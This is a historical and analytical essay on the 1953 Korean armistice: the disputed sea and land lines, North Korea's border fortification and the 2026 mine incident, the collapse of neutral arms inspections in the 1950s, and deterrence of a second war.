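At the end of the war the UN Command's navy controlled the waters around Korea and held islands off both coasts. Under paragraph 13(b) each side gave back the islands that the other had controlled before the war. Off the west coast the two sides divided the islands along an old provincial boundary, except that the UN Command kept Baengnyeong, Daecheong, Socheong, Yeonpyeong and Udo, which lie close to the North Korean shore.

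The commanders had settled who held each island but not who held the water around it. Under paragraph 15 each navy must "respect" the water "contiguous" to land under the other side's control, but the agreement sets no width for it. The UN Command had wanted three nautical miles and the communist side twelve. Under a twelve-mile limit, the islands would sit in North Korean waters.

The UN Command filled the gap on its own with the Northern Limit Line (NLL), which runs between the five island groups and the northern coast. Most accounts say that General Clark set it on 30 August 1953. In January 1974, CIA analysts found no document for it from before about 1960, and traced its current form to an order by the American naval commander in Korea in January 1965. They said it was meant to keep the Command's own ships from going too far north. This makes sense, because the Command's ally South Korea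 had just tried to wreck the armistice.

The Command did not need North Korea's consent to restrict its own ships, and it does not appear to have formally notified the North. But South Korea came to treat the line as a border. North Korea did not seriously challenge it until late 1973, when it sent patrol boats across and told the MAC that the waters around the islands were North Korean. In 1999 it announced its own sea boundary, much farther south.

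South Korea argues that the North accepted the NLL by respecting it for so long. It also relies on a 1992 protocol to the Basic Agreement, which leaves each side the areas it has controlled until they agree on a sea boundary. The protocol is probably the better argument, though by relying on it South Korea concedes that the boundary is still open. A State Department cable sent in February 1975 under Henry Kissinger's name acknowledged that the Command had set the line unilaterally and that North Korea had not accepted it.

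The North and South Korean navies have clashed over these waters several times, most seriously between 1999 and 2010. Smaller disputes continue. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026) noted that the South Korean coast guard was struggling to deal with Chinese and North Korean fishing boats near the line without provoking the North.

The armistice has a better arrangement for the Han River estuary, where the land line reaches the sea. Paragraph 5 opens the estuary to civilian shipping from both sides wherever they hold opposite banks. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the UN Command still notifies the North Korean army before operating there.

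### How the land line faded

The two sides maintained the markers regularly until 1973, when a clash broke out during repair work. Antena 3 reports dozens of dead on both sides, though that toll is uncertain. Maintenance then stopped, and floods, landslides and erosion carried most of the markers away. The New York Times report gives fewer than 200 surviving markers, and the Polish broadcaster RMF24 (2026) gives about 200. *North Korea's border fortification raises questions over DMZ buffer role* (Bahk, 2026) cites a South Korean defence ministry figure of about 250 from October 2026. Even by the ministry's figure, only about one marker per kilometre remains, down from five.

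Both armies moved into the buffer. During the 1960s and 1970s the South gradually shifted its fence north of the zone's southern edge, and the North moved its boundary south, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Concerns of friction grow over Seoul's request for UNC cooperation* (2026). Some southern guard posts have operated inside the DMZ ever since. The newspaper reports that the southern fence stands inside the zone along up to half its length. Another of its articles, *Defense Ministry proposes joint, partial management of DMZ to U.S* (2026), puts the land behind the fence at about 30 per cent of the southern half. The two figures could both be right, because the first measures length and the second measures area.

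The rule about clearing mines did not last either. South Korean forces laid mines after 1953 to stop infiltrators. In 2020 the South Korean Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that the DMZ held 380,000 mines, according to Bahk. United Nations Command's *UNC FAQs (Frequently Asked Questions)* puts the combined number of mines and unexploded shells at up to two million.

With most markers gone, each army relies on its own map. According to RMF24, South Korea uses an American map from 2004, the UN Command uses coordinates it set in 2016, and North Korea uses its own criteria. Seoul and the Command both worked from the armistice maps, the surviving markers and the terrain, but their lines differ in some places.

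In 2018, during a short thaw, the two Koreas agreed to demolish some of their guard posts in the DMZ. Officers from both sides were supposed to meet on the MDL to inspect the work, but they could not agree where the line was. They could not simply compare coordinates, because the South used the American GPS satellites and the North used the Russian Glonass system. In the end they raised yellow flags where they proposed to meet, which worked because both sides wanted the inspections to happen. A retired South Korean general who had negotiated with the North said in November 2026 that there was "no agreed" line inside the DMZ (Park, 2026, *Seoul must defend its understanding of border with North Korea, ex-general says*).

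### Fortification since April 2024

A vague line mattered less while few people went near it. That changed after Kim Jong Un declared the two Koreas hostile states in late 2023. In April 2024 his army began clearing land, laying mines and building fences, walls, anti-tank barriers and military roads along the line. It also cut the two road and rail corridors to the South.

About 5,000 troops took part in the work in the first half of 2026, up from about 1,000 a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea’s Military Demarcation Line fortification violates 1953 armistice, says Seoul* (2026). By August, Bahk reports, they had cleared about 90 per cent of the planned area and finished between 30 and 60 per cent of the fences and minefields, depending on the area. The South Korean military expects them to finish around 2028.

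RMF24 reports that North Korea has laid about 960,000 mines along the border since early 2024, which would be nearly a thousand a day. The figure comes from South Korean lawmakers citing their own army. Outside observers cannot count buried mines, so it is best treated as a rough estimate from an interested party.

Crossings of the MDL have also risen. South Korea counted 17 in all of 2025 (Xinhua, *S. Korean military fires warning shots*, 2026) and only five in 2026 by late June (Yang, *UNC and Defense Ministry in Continued Dispute*). There were then about 20 in August, 30 in September, 30 in October and 10 in November up to the 27th, or about 90 in four months (Jeong, *North Korean troops cross military demarcation line 40 times since October*). The drop in November may reflect the onset of winter or the progress of the work, but one month is too little to tell.

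Under their rules of engagement, South Korean troops broadcast a warning when northern soldiers approach the line and fire warning shots when the soldiers cross it. Xinhua reported the first warning shots of 2026 in mid-August, so the few crossings before late June apparently drew none. By late November the army was firing warning shots every day, according to Yu Yong-weon, the opposition lawmaker who obtained the figures. He concluded that the response was not much of a deterrent and called for stronger action.

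Brigadier General Kim Sung Yoon, who heads intelligence analysis in the South Korean army, told The New York Times that the northern soldiers did not seem to believe they had broken the line, and that his troops saw them check their own map after the warnings. If he is right, stronger action would mean shooting at men who think they are on their own side of the line. The daily crossings also weaken the DMZ as a warning system, because they make it harder to notice an intrusion with a different purpose.

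### Whether the fortification breaks the armistice

South Korea and the UN Command disagree publicly about whether any of this is allowed. On 22 June 2026 the South Korean defence ministry called the North's barriers a "clear violation", after new reports that northern troops had put up fences 80 to 90 metres from the MDL and cleared land as close as 5 to 10 metres from it. Ministry spokesperson Chung Binna based the claim on paragraph 1, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea slams N. Korea's expanded border fencing as armistice agreement violation* (2026). She argued that the armistice created the buffer to prevent incidents, and that building up to the line defeats that purpose.

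The UN Command answered within two days with a fact sheet. According to The Korea Herald's *UNC reaffirms N. Korea's border-hardening measures not in violation of Armistice Agreement*, the Command classed fences, roads and land clearing as civil administration and said North Korea could also lay defensive mines, as long as everything stayed north of the MDL and no heavy weapons came in. The Korea Herald's *Why Seoul, UNC see North Korea's DMZ activities differently* reports that the Command said South Korea had more than 36 road, fence and clearing projects in the southern half of the DMZ. The Command also disclosed that the North Korean army had told it in advance about some of the work. UN Command officers had warned northern troops who came too close to the line, and the troops had pulled back.

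The wording of the armistice does not fully support either side. Paragraph 1 states a purpose, and it is hard to see how that purpose would ban fences at 90 metres but allow them at 900. The Command's reading is also strained, because the commanders of 1953 ordered minefields removed from the zone, and it is odd to treat laying new ones as civil administration. If the work does count as civil administration, the limit of 1,000 people at a time applies to it. The 5,000 troops reported in 2026 were assigned to the whole project, so that figure does not show how many were inside the zone on any one day.

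The Command's position makes more sense as a practical one. Both armies stopped following the strict terms decades ago, and if the North's fences are violations, so are many of the South's. A rule requiring only that the work be north of the line and free of heavy weapons is easier to apply evenly, and it keeps the northern officers talking. But it depends entirely on knowing where the line is.

Officials and analysts also disagree about whether a hardened border is more dangerous. Michael Bosack, a former deputy secretary of the Command's side of the MAC, wrote that he had seen no sign that the work was hostile. He thinks it causes "political friction at the top" but will reduce unauthorised crossings in the long run, according to IANS's *North Korea's border reinforcement move not violation of Armistice Agreement* (2026). Minefields and anti-tank ditches also hinder an army attacking across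 them. But Yoo Ji-hoon of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses told Bahk that the practical buffer could shrink even if the DMZ keeps its formal width. Officials in Seoul also fear that the North will fence along its own version of the line, pushing the MDL south in practice.

These arguments concern different risks. Fortification probably makes a North Korean invasion through these sectors less likely, but the building work makes small clashes more likely while it lasts. Once the fences are finished, clashes may become less frequent, except where a fence stands on ground the South claims.

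South Korea and the Command also disagree over who may enter the southern half of the zone. Lawmakers of the ruling Democratic Party have proposed bills that would let the government approve civilian visits for purposes such as ecology or religion. The Command's officials called the bills "completely at odds" with the armistice and said that passing them would mean South Korea had removed itself from it, Seo (2026) reports in *UNC officials blast proposed DMZ access bills as 'completely at odds'*. The officials accept that the land is South Korean territory but say that control of entry is a separate matter. The Command relies on paragraphs 9 and 10 of the armistice, as Croizer (2025) explains in *UNC Statement on UNCMAC authorities and procedures*, although South Korean army units do most of the policing. The text favours the Command, but when it was written nobody expected foreign officers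 to be deciding on such visits seventy years later.

### The mines of 21 September

On 21 September 2026, 18 South Korean soldiers entered an overgrown part of the DMZ near Paju, at the western end of the line, where no South Korean soldier had set foot for decades. They were clearing a path so that UN Command officials could inspect an area where they suspected the North of laying mines on the southern side. Two mines exploded soon after the soldiers arrived, injuring three of them, including a battalion commander who lost his left leg.

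A joint investigation by South Korea and the UN Command concluded on 5 October that North Korea had deliberately planted the mines, possibly as recently as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *DMZ blast exposes heightened dangers along North Korea-South Korea border*. The mines lay 10 metres south of the MDL. DW's *South Korea airs concerns over North Korean border activity* (2026) reported that the Command had called mines laid south of the line "an automatic violation" in its June fact sheet, so this time the Command agreed with Seoul.

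Ten metres is a fifth of the width of the original pencil line. Rain can wash mines around the DMZ, but the finding that someone planted these deliberately makes that explanation unlikely. The soldiers who laid them may still not have known they were on the southern side, and The Straits Times calls it unclear whether this was a provocation or a mistake about the line. A suspicion had prompted the inspection, and the mines confirmed it.

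Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister and spokeswoman, called the findings a fabrication and threatened "immediate and merciless" retaliation if the South took action. On 6 October the North's foreign ministry warned that its border guards would respond if even a spark of fire went a millimetre over the border, though neither army's map is nearly that precise.

### Offers to redraw the line

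In November 2025 South Korea's defence ministry proposed military talks to agree on where the line runs, but North Korea did not reply. The ministry said it had asked for talks through the UN Command, but according to Yang the Command denied passing the message on.

After the mine blast, Unification Minister Chung Dong-young proposed talks on 2 October 2026, and the defence ministry formally offered them on 23 October. The ministry proposed that the two armies verify the line on land together, restore their military phone lines and find ways to prevent accidental clashes. It was also open to including the UN Command. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul proposes talks with Pyongyang over disputed MDL, but response unlikely*, these would be the first formal talks between the two militaries since October 2018.

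Two days before the formal offer, North Korean state media quoted Kim Jong Un as saying the border should be "a permanent line never to be crossed". Pak Jong-chon, an adviser to the North's defence ministry, said the same day that his army knew where its borderline was "better than any others".

Experts told Hwang (2026), in *MDL issue requires concessions unlikely from either side*, that neither side is likely to make the concessions needed to agree on the line. If North Korea accepted the UN Command's coordinates, it would be admitting to mining the southern side. South Korea would give up ground that its soldiers have guarded since 1953 if it accepted the northern line, and its government would have to explain that decision to voters weeks after a northern mine crippled one of its officers.

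## Limiting arms and inspecting the limits

The line and the buffer kept the two armies apart, but either side could have used the truce to prepare a new attack. So the commanders agreed in paragraph 13 of the armistice not to bring extra troops or better weapons into Korea, and asked officers from four neutral countries to check. The inspections lasted less than three years, and the limit on weapons lasted less than four.

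### What the commanders agreed to limit

Paragraph 13(c) of *The Korean War Armistice Agreement* let each side replace departing troops man for man, as long as its total arrivals since the armistice never exceeded its total departures. Neither side could bring in more than 35,000 replacements a month.

Paragraph 13(d) let each side replace combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition that had been lost, worn out or used up, but only piece for piece, with items "of the same effectiveness and the same type". An army that followed this rule would have kept its July 1953 arsenal for as long as the armistice lasted. The two sides did not agree on a definition of combat aircraft until the end of November 1953. The definition appears in the *Index to Agreements Subsequent to the Signing of the Armistice Agreement* (2017) and covers reconnaissance planes and planes designed to carry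 weapons, even when they have none on board.

Replacement troops and weapons could enter only through five "ports of entry" on each side, some of them inland. In the South these were Inchon, Pusan, Kunsan, Taegu and Kangnung, and in the North Sinuiju, Manpo, Sinanju, Chongjin and Hungnam. Each side had to report its arrivals and departures every day and, for weapons, say what had happened to the items being replaced. In September 1953 the two sides agreed that weapons shipments could be reported up to ten days after they arrived, although port officials were supposed to tell the inspectors about them in advance.

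The commanders did not require either side to declare the weapons it already had in Korea. An inspector who found a jet fighter had no list to check it against, so he could not know whether it had arrived before or after the signing.

### Two neutrals from each side

According to *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär 2023), an edition of Swiss diplomatic documents, the UN Command wanted each side to inspect the other without restriction. The communist side resisted, and the delegates settled on the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC) instead. The Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the communist side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Paragraph 37 counted a country as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified even though they were allies of the Soviet Union.

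Each country sent one senior officer to the commission, which could act only when equal numbers from the two pairs were present. Twenty inspection teams worked under it, each with at least four officers, half from each pair. Ten of the teams were stationed at the ports of entry, and the other ten waited near Panmunjom. Under paragraph 28, either side's senior officer on the MAC could ask for a visit to any place outside the DMZ where someone had reported a violation.

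In practice, one side could stop an investigation at almost any stage. If the UN Command suspected that North Korea had flown new jets to one of its airfields, it could ask for a mobile team, but the Polish and Czechoslovak officers had to agree to send it. The northern army then had to let the team onto the airfield and show it the records. The team's officers had to agree on what they had seen, because a report by only some of them counted as "information only". The MAC could take no final action until the four members of the commission had evaluated the report. The MAC was also split evenly and had no chairman to break a tie.

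The armistice's own rules also made inspection hard. The inspectors had to make sure that a replacement was no more effective than the original, but paragraph 42(c) did not let them examine any weapon's secret characteristics.

The commission that took custody of the prisoners avoided this kind of deadlock because it had five members and decided by majority vote. A fifth member could also have broken ties on the NNSC, which might then have sent teams promptly and published findings, but a majority vote could not have forced North Korea to open its hangars to inspectors.

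### What the inspectors saw

In the North the inspectors saw very little. Drawing mainly on Swedish, Swiss and South Korean accounts, Jonsson (2006) reports in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* that the teams had to announce an inspection two hours ahead, could not look at original documents, and checked only the transports the northern authorities had told them about. At Manpo, on the Chinese border, they inspected about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the declarations exactly. Sinanju had no traffic. In November 1953 Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, inspected the two railway stations at Sinuiju with a party of about thirty and found boxes of apples and some scrap.

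When the ports were quiet, the inspectors had no way to tell whether North Korea was importing no weapons or importing them somewhere else along its border with China. James Lee, who later advised the Command's side of the MAC, wrote that there was strong evidence of aircraft coming in outside the ports.

The South had plenty of traffic to inspect. A Swedish military textbook from 1985 says that the southern side reported "quickly and probably fairly" at first. Grafström, however, thought the UN Command was notoriously careless with its weapons reports. From April 1954 the Command restricted the inspectors much as the North did. It stopped showing them original documents and made them apply before they could watch a troop rotation.

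By 1956 the head of the Swiss delegation, Real, thought the South had become the bigger problem. He wrote a report at the end of his posting, which historians later published. *Tätigkeit der schweizerischen Delegation in der Neutralen Überwachungskommission in Korea, Februar-September 1956* (Real, 2023) describes massive restrictions at the southern ports that were hard to reconcile with the wording or purpose of the armistice. The Command had handed much of the work at the ports to South Korean services, and its security measures were meant mainly to prevent clashes between South Koreans and the inspectors. It sometimes offered helicopter flights over a port instead of a visit, which Real accepted only as an exception. His testimony carries some weight because the Command had nominated his country, so he had little reason to flatter the North.

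The Command did have reason to worry about clashes. President Rhee's government regarded the Poles and Czechoslovaks as enemy agents, and around New Year 1955 the South Korean chief of police advised them to leave "peacefully", since he could not guarantee their safety. In August 1955 about 1,200 railway workers and 300 war veterans tried to storm the inspectors' compound on Wolmi-do, an island at Inchon. American soldiers drove them back with tear gas.

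### The jets at Uiju

An early case shows how little the commission could establish. On 24 August 1953 the communist side asked for a mobile team to investigate whether the UN Command had obstructed North Korean Red Cross workers at three prison camps in the South. The four delegations could not agree on what the investigation had found, and they sent the MAC no joint report.

On 12 October the Command made its own request, for an inspection of the airfield at Uiju, near the Chinese border. Its intelligence officers believed that North Korea had brought in jet fighters packed in containers right after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members asked how such a shipment could have been possible and refused to send a team. They objected to the wording of the request and argued that a side could refuse an inspection, which contradicts the armistice. When a team did go, it inspected the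 airfield but not the area around it, and found no containers.

The dispute then turned to how long the fighters had been in Korea. The Swiss member asked the base commander for the flight log, which might have answered this, but the commander refused. The Czechoslovak delegation proposed reporting that the planes had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign that, so again there was no report. A truthful declaration of existing weapons in July 1953 would have helped.

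In February 1954 the Swedish member asked his colleagues whether they meant to send teams north only when North Korea admitted a violation. If so, he said, they might as well cancel paragraph 28. By then the NNSC had used four of its ten mobile teams, and the two sides soon cut the total from ten to six.

### The end of the inspections, 1954 to 1956

Sweden and Switzerland were the first members to want out. General Paul Mohn, Grafström's successor, called for abolishing the commission in April 1954, and in December the Swedish ambassador told the United Nations that his country might have to reconsider taking part. Early in 1955 the Department of the Army in Washington laid out a plan for General John Hull, then the UN commander. The Command would first propose abolishing the NNSC, the outcome the Swiss and Swedes preferred. If the communist side refused, the Command would try to reduce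 the number of teams to no more than two, based in the DMZ.

The Americans also pressed Sweden and Switzerland to withdraw on their own. Both refused because they did not want to damage their relations with China and the Soviet Union by leaving on American terms.

The four delegations did agree on a smaller cut. On 13 April 1955 the Swedes proposed taking every team out of the ports. A week later the Poles and Czechoslovaks offered to halve the teams instead, and on 3 May all four signed a compromise. According to the *Index to Agreements Subsequent to the Signing of the Armistice Agreement*, the compromise took the teams out of two ports on each side and reduced the remaining teams to as few as two officers each. The two armies did not approve it until the end of August. After that, six teams remained in Korea.

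On 31 May 1956 General Robert Gard, the Command's senior officer on the MAC, announced that the Command was suspending the parts of the armistice that governed the NNSC's work in the South. He blamed North Korean violations and Polish and Czechoslovak obstruction. He said the North had filed 162 reports on combat material, none of which mentioned aircraft, while the Command had filed 1,969 in the same period. The difference in totals proves little, since an army supplied by sea from the United States would file more reports anyway. The lack of aircraft reports is harder to explain, because any air force loses planes in ordinary flying and North Korea was claiming to have replaced none.

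Real thought that the military complaint was the underlying cause of the decision but that other pressures explained its timing. Rhee's government was threatening new demonstrations, and the Americans were disappointed with the slow progress of Swiss and Swedish diplomacy. He also noted that the accusations against the Poles and Czechoslovaks mostly concerned events from 1953 to the summer of 1955.

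On 5 June the NNSC tried to save a joint arrangement. All four members offered to withdraw the teams provisionally if the commission kept the right to send them out again, but the two armies could not agree on this. On the evening of 8 June Gard wrote that the suspension would take effect the next day. The commission met after midnight and ordered every team, north and south, to stop work and return to Panmunjom. Real formally protested the lack of courtesy. Gard had called the measure provisional, but Real expected it to become permanent because of the conditions the Command set for lifting it.

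In August the American government reported the decision to the United Nations as a "remedial step", according to the State Department. Jonsson argues that the decision violated paragraphs 61 and 62 of the armistice because the two commanders had not agreed to the change, and the text is hard to read any other way. The Command could reply that it was responding to breaches by the other side, but the armistice has no rule that lets one side suspend a paragraph for that reason.

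### The end of the weapons limit, 1957 to 1958

Paragraph 13(d) stayed in force for another year without anybody inspecting the ports. American commanders had wanted to drop it for some time, and on 31 January 1955 the UN commander had proposed cancelling both 13(c) and 13(d), even if the other countries with troops in Korea objected. The Army supported him, but the Defense Department thought cancelling them unilaterally was legally and politically unwise. Jonsson writes that officials easily agreed that Poland and Czechoslovakia were hostile but found it much harder to prove that the North had broken the limits.

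On 21 June 1957 the Command told the MAC that it would no longer observe 13(d) until the military balance was restored and the North had shown by its actions that it meant to keep the armistice. A week later it stopped reporting its weapons shipments. The Polish and Czechoslovak members wanted the NNSC to condemn this as a threat to peace. The Swedes and Swiss replied that the matter was outside the commission's mandate, so the NNSC again took no position.

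In January 1958 the United States brought Honest John rockets and 280-millimetre cannon to South Korea, both of which could fire nuclear warheads. Matador cruise missiles, which could reach China and the Soviet Union, followed about a year later. None of these weapons had been in Korea in 1953, so no reading of "the same type" could have covered them.

### Who broke the limits first

The UN Command said it had kept to 13(d) and ended up with obsolete equipment, while the North had brought in modern aircraft outside the ports from the first weeks of the armistice. North Korea said it had imported nothing in breach of the ban. It accused the United States of wrecking the armistice to turn South Korea into a colony and a nuclear base.

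Neutral observers had little independent information. According to a United Nations record of a General Assembly debate on Korea, the Indian delegate, Krishna Menon, apparently noted that most of the information about alleged violations had come from the South Korean authorities or the UN Command. Real wrote that the NNSC probably could not have judged whether the Command's reasons were sound, even if that had been its job.

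The order of events is clearer for the inspections than for the weapons. The North obstructed the teams from August 1953, about eight months before the South introduced similar restrictions. The North probably also imported aircraft secretly, since it refused to show a flight log that might have cleared it and never reported replacing a single plane. But the evidence is circumstantial, and American officials privately had trouble proving the charge. The first breach of the arms limits that nobody disputes happened was the Command's, because the Command announced it. The American record was also worse than Gard claimed. Jonsson points out that the Command had itself restricted the inspectors, and that weapons and equipment went into the South while the Command was asking to end the limits.

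### What was left of the commission

After June 1956 the NNSC did office work, compiling the daily reports of both sides and sending its evaluation to the MAC. From July 1957 it evaluated only the reports on personnel. The Swiss delegation shrank from 96 men to 14.

Once the commission could no longer hinder rearmament, the South stopped trying to abolish it. The South Korean government, which had let crowds besiege the inspectors in 1955, thanked the Swedes in 1957, and Rhee praised the Swedish and Swiss work in a radio interview in 1959. Northern officers told the Swedish delegation privately that the commission was the only obstacle to a new war. A Swedish delegate, Colonel Tore Wigforss, thought an aggressor might hesitate to attack through a camp full of neutral officers. Jonsson takes such remarks as a sign that the commission helped keep the peace, but they are better evidence that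 both sides found it convenient, since each feared that closing it would hand the other a propaganda victory. At the fifth anniversary in 1958, the Swiss delegate questioned whether the commission still had a reason to exist.

North Korea broke up the original membership after the Cold War, when its former allies had become democracies. When Czechoslovakia divided in 1993, North Korea treated the country's seat as ended, although the UN Command recognised the Czech Republic as the successor. The delegation left on 3 April that year. The Polish delegation had to leave its camp on the northern side in early 1995. Poland never gave up its mandate, and its officers now attend some meetings by travelling through South Korea. From May 1995 the Swiss and Swedes needed the northern army's permission to enter the northern half of the conference area at Panmunjom.

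Five Swiss and five Swedish officers still live in a camp on the southern side of the line and meet every week. They observe American and South Korean exercises, keep track of troop numbers in the South, and sometimes join the UN Command's investigations. When North Koreans arrive in the South, the officers may interview them to learn whether they want to go back. They still write reports for the North, which ignores them. Until 2014 they signalled a new report by opening the door on the northern side of their hut, but they stopped after North Korea called this offensive. Zala and colleagues write that since 1956 people have regarded the commission's mere presence as a guarantee of the armistice.

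### Why the line outlasted the limits

The same commanders agreed to the weapons limit and the military line on the same day. The weapons limit was gone within four years, but the armies still face each other across the 1953 line, despite missing markers and recent crossings. The three most natural explanations are how easily each side could see a breach, how much it wanted to rearm, and how little access the inspectors had.

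Visibility mattered, because soldiers on both sides can see a battalion cross the line without a neutral officer's help, while a jet can arrive in a crate at night, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest enemy soldier. But both sides also broke rules that were easy to check. In the first days of the armistice, the MAC agreed that police in the DMZ would carry only pistols and non-automatic rifles. Both sides then sent in combat troops wearing armbands, according to Jonsson, and by 1965 most of the northern checkpoints were fortifications. The other side could see all of this through binoculars. The Command also did not hide its decision to abandon 13(d), so poor visibility can explain the suspicion of the early years but not how the limit ended.

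The wish to modernise explains the failure of the weapons limits better than weak inspection does. Staying behind a line is about as hard for an army every year, but keeping to 1953 weapons gets harder as the enemy's newer models appear and spare parts run out. Comparing the limits on soldiers and weapons tests this explanation fairly directly, because both relied on the same inspectors, ports and weak procedure. In 1957 the Command stopped its reports on weapons for good but treated the break in its reports on personnel as temporary, and the NNSC went on evaluating troop movements. The limit on soldiers survived, at least as a routine of reporting, because neither side was eager to add foreign troops by then. China withdrew the last of its army in 1958.

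Better access might have made the weapons limit last longer. Grafström estimated that effective control would take about a hundred inspection sites instead of the five on each side. With that many, the inspectors might have caught the North importing jets or, if the North was innocent, taken away the Command's best argument for leaving. But the Command already believed its own intelligence, even a proven violation would only have gone to the MAC for more negotiation, and the Americans would still have wanted newer weapons.

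The line and the arms limit also differ in what each side can do about a breach. When soldiers cross the line, the other army can drive them back, and the line stays where it was. When one side imports new jets, the other can protest, go to war or import jets of its own, but if it imports jets, the limit no longer holds. The buffer zone rules followed the same pattern as the arms limit. When one army fortified its posts or moved its fence forward, the other did the same, and the zone filled with weapons while the line down the middle stayed in place.

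## Deterring a second war

By 1958 the armistice no longer did much to stop either side from arming. Apart from the buffer zone, the main deterrent to a new war was what each side expected it to bring. The Unified Command had counted on this from the start.

Proving that a threat prevented a war is hard, because there are no battles to study. Korea offers more evidence than most cases. Diplomats from China, Hungary, East Germany, India and elsewhere recorded what Kim Il Sung said, or what they had heard he said, about a new war in 1965 and 1975. Their reports show that he was interested in war and careful about it, but they are much less clear about what held him back.

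### How the threat works

American and South Korean forces can deter an invasion by being able to defeat it, so that the North would lose much of its army and gain no ground it could keep. They can also threaten punishment by destroying things the northern leaders value, such as their cities or their hold on power, whether or not the invasion succeeds. Kim Il Sung knew from the bombing of 1950 to 1953 what punishment could look like. In October 1965 he told Chinese visitors that a country as small as his could not make atomic weapons and could "only rely on digging tunnels", according to the UMD Digital Archive's *Record of Conversation between Kim Il Sung and the Chinese Delegation* (1965). He expected the tunnels under Pyongyang to be more or less complete within a year.

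The North can threaten punishment too, by shelling Seoul. Estimates of how many people a bombardment would kill depend on assumptions about how many guns can reach the city, whether they fire at homes or military bases, how many people reach shelter, and above all how long the guns can fire before the other side destroys them. An estimate for the first hour of a surprise attack can differ enormously from one for a week of war without either being wrong.

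The credibility of the southern side's threats depends heavily on whether the United States would fight. The Mutual Defense Treaty is worded so that a president or Congress could do very little. American troops in the path of an invasion make that much harder, because many of them might die on the first day, and a president could hardly stay out of the war after that. Such a garrison, often called a tripwire, does not have to be big enough to stop the attack.

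As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose a northern leader values unifying Korea by force at 100 and continued peace at 0. If the Americans stay out, he has a 60 per cent chance of winning and his losses from the war are 20, so attacking is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40. If they fight, his chance of winning falls to 10 per cent and his losses rise to 60, so attacking is worth 0.1 × 100 − 60 = −50. If q is the chance that the Americans fight, he does better by attacking than by keeping the peace when 40 × (1 − q) is larger than 50 × q, which is true when q is below about 44 per cent.

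Now suppose China refuses to help him, and his chance of beating the South without American intervention falls to 30 per cent. Attacking is then worth only 10 if the Americans stay out, and he gains by attacking only if q is below about 17 per cent. The same American garrison now deters him more. A stronger South Korean army has the same effect. So does a growing northern economy, because he would lose more if it were bombed in a war.

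Real leaders do not know these numbers and can get them badly wrong. The secretary of state's January 1950 list gave the North a reason to think q was low, but the Americans fought.

The garrison also restrained the South. *Sino-American Rapprochement and China’s Dilemma in Dealing with the Korean Peninsula Issue* (Shen and Lin, 2024) reports that Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told Zhou Enlai in October 1971 that a small American force would stay in Korea partly to keep the South Korean army from crossing the demarcation line. Kissinger had a reason to say this, since he wanted Zhou to accept the troops, but it matches Clark's warning to Rhee in 1953 against starting a war.

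### What Kim said about war in 1965

In October 2013 Cheng Xiaohe, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, told a seminar in Seoul that Kim had asked China in 1965 to send troops for a second Korean War. Cheng cited a declassified report by Hao Deqing, then China's ambassador in Pyongyang. According to the South China Morning Post, Hao wrote that Kim planned to go to war soon because he saw no other way to unify Korea.

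In *Sino-DPRK Relations and Kim Il Sung's Militant Strategy, 1965-1967*, the historian Balázs Szalontai (2016) set this claim beside two conflicting accounts. He published a Hungarian embassy report of 30 May 1965, according to which Hao had told East European ambassadors that China and North Korea had agreed to create a pretext and then attack the American forces along the demarcation line at a suitable time. Hao described this as part of a surprise offensive stretching from Indochina to Korea. A CIA report of 1968 instead cited sources who said that, from January 1966, the Chinese had urged Kim to open a second front in Korea to relieve the communist forces in Vietnam, and that he had refused.

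Both of the 1965 accounts came from Hao. He told his own government that Kim wanted a war, and he told foreign ambassadors that China and Kim had agreed on one. József Kovács, the Hungarian ambassador who wrote the report, found it suspicious that a Chinese ambassador would confide such a secret to diplomats who were bound to pass it to Moscow. Szalontai suspects Hao meant them to pass it on. China was trying to warn the United States against widening the Vietnam War that spring, and a rumour of a great offensive in Asia would have helped. He also thinks Hao may have wanted to make the Soviet Union distrust Kim, because Moscow and Pyongyang were repairing their relations. China's top leaders at the time saw a new Korean war as a worst case that would bring fighting with the Americans onto Chinese soil.

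Hao co-signed a record of what Kim told the Chinese delegation on 28 October 1965. It was a report to Hao's own ministries, so he had less reason to embellish it than he did with foreigners. Kim said that war seemed "inevitable" and that the North would need China's help if it broke out, but he described a war that the Americans might start. He said that he was not ready to expand the struggle against the South, and would not "provoke things" unless he was certain of doing it correctly. For the time being he preferred subversion. He told the delegation that strengthening the North's work inside South Korea was better than adding a division to his army, and that he had sent a senior party official to South Vietnam for two months to study methods.

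Kovács also reported evidence from sources other than Hao. Yi Hyo-sun, a North Korean official, had told the Cuban ambassador that his country was ready but reluctant to act against the Americans. The socialist countries were quarrelling among themselves, and Yi was not sure they would support an attack. The Polish ambassador said that the North was concentrating troops near the line. On a visit to Panmunjom in May, Kovács saw new anti-tank obstacles in the northern half of the DMZ, the first along that road since 1953. They were stones 50 to 60 centimetres across, on soft soil, and a Polish colonel did not think they would stop a tank.

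Such obstacles suggest that the northern army was preparing to defend against an attack, though an army planning to attack might also want to protect its rear. Together, the 1965 documents show that Kim regarded war as a real possibility and wanted to know what China would do, but not that he had decided to invade. Szalontai concludes that the accounts may be compatible, since each covers only one episode in a relationship full of manipulation, and that the alleged request for troops needs more research in several countries' archives.

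### Raids instead of an invasion

Kim expanded the struggle a year later. In October 1966 he told a party conference that reunification could not wait. Shen and Lin count 50 military incidents between North and South in 1966, 566 in 1967 and 761 in 1968. In January 1968 Northern commandos tried to reach the presidential palace in Seoul, and the North seized an American intelligence ship. In April 1969 it shot down an American reconnaissance plane with 31 people aboard.

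The United States had about 64,000 troops in South Korea before it began withdrawing some in 1970, but they did not deter North Korean raids. A threat of full-scale war is more believable as a response to an invasion than to a commando raid, and Kim Il Sung could reasonably doubt that the Americans would go that far. He was willing to take large risks short of an invasion, and the sharp rise in raids suggests that he was not simply a cautious man who had lost interest in the South.

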